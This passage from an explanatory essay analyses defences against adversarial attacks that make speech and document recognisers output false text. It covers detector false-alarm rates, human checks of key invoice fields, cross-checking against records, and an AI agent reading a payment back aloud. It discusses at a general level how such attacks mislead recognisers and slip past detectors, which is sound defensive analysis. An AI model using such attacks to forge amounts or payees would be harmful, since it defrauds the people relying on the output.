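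0.95 × 0.0001 / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

or slightly less than 1%. Out of a million documents, 100 are attacked and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 clean ones.

The detector may still be worth using despite its many false alarms. Reviewing the 10,094 flagged documents at a minute each takes 168 hours, while reviewing all one million takes 16,667. If an undetected attack costs $1,000, each alarm saves $9.41 on average, so the detector pays for itself if a review costs less than that. These savings depend on reviewers staying alert through about a hundred false alarms for each real one, which many won't do.

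Reducing false alarms makes alarms far more reliable than catching the last few attacks does. Nearly half the alarms would be right with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but still only 1% would be right if the detector caught every attack at the old false-alarm rate. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that a recogniser used by the public needs an extremely low rate, and they report catching most targeted attacks with no false alarms, but they had only 100 clean recordings. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would produce no false alarms on 100 recordings about 5% of the time, so the experiment can't show that the rate is low enough.

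Combining two detectors can help. If the second had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, 47% of the documents that both flagged would be real attacks. In practice, their mistakes would overlap, since a smudged page or a strong accent is likely to cause errors in both.

### Checking decisive fields against the source

A person who looks at the original invoice will see the true amount, even if the recogniser output a different one. Checking the output against the source is therefore the only method here that detects readable false text, requires no knowledge of the attack and remains as effective when the attacker knows about it. It also catches ordinary misreadings, but it is labour-intensive.

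Checking only the fields that matter reduces the work. A program can cut the amount, the date and the payee out of the scanned invoice and show each one next to the recogniser's reading. If each comparison takes five seconds, three fields on 1,000 invoices take a little over four hours. At a wage of $30 an hour, one comparison costs about 4 cents. A check is worth making when

(chance that the field is wrong) × (loss if nobody notices) > (cost of the check)

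If one field in 10,000 is wrong, checking pays for any field where an error would cost more than about $417. If ordinary misreadings raise the chance to one in 1,000, the threshold drops to about $42. All these figures are invented, and they assume the reviewer never misses an error. But a reviewer who has already seen "$5,000" on the screen may only glance at the image before agreeing. Typing the amount from the image first and then comparing would be safer but slower.

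Software can check some fields without human review. A payment program can compare an invoice with the purchase order and look up the payee's account in the company's records. This catches a false amount however natural it looks, unless the attacker has also altered those records.

Negations are harder to check because they can be anywhere in a text, and the dangerous ones may be missing from it. When background noise made Whisper drop the "don't" from a patient's remark about a rash, the transcript contained no negation for a program to highlight. A reviewer would have to replay every statement about symptoms, allergies and doses, including the ones that look straightforward. If a ten-minute consultation contains 20 such statements and each takes six seconds to replay, the check takes at least two minutes. The clinic also has to keep the recording until the check is done.

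Some people can't compare the output with its source. A deaf person can't listen to the recording behind a caption, and a blind person can't look at the scanned page. Xie and colleagues raise a similar concern about people who rely on audio more than text, who may have little chance to verify what a speech recogniser wrote or to notice interference. When the transcript is an instruction to an AI agent to send money, the agent could first read the amount and payee back aloud. These are easier to check by ear than a whole transcript, and the person who gave the instruction knows what both should be.
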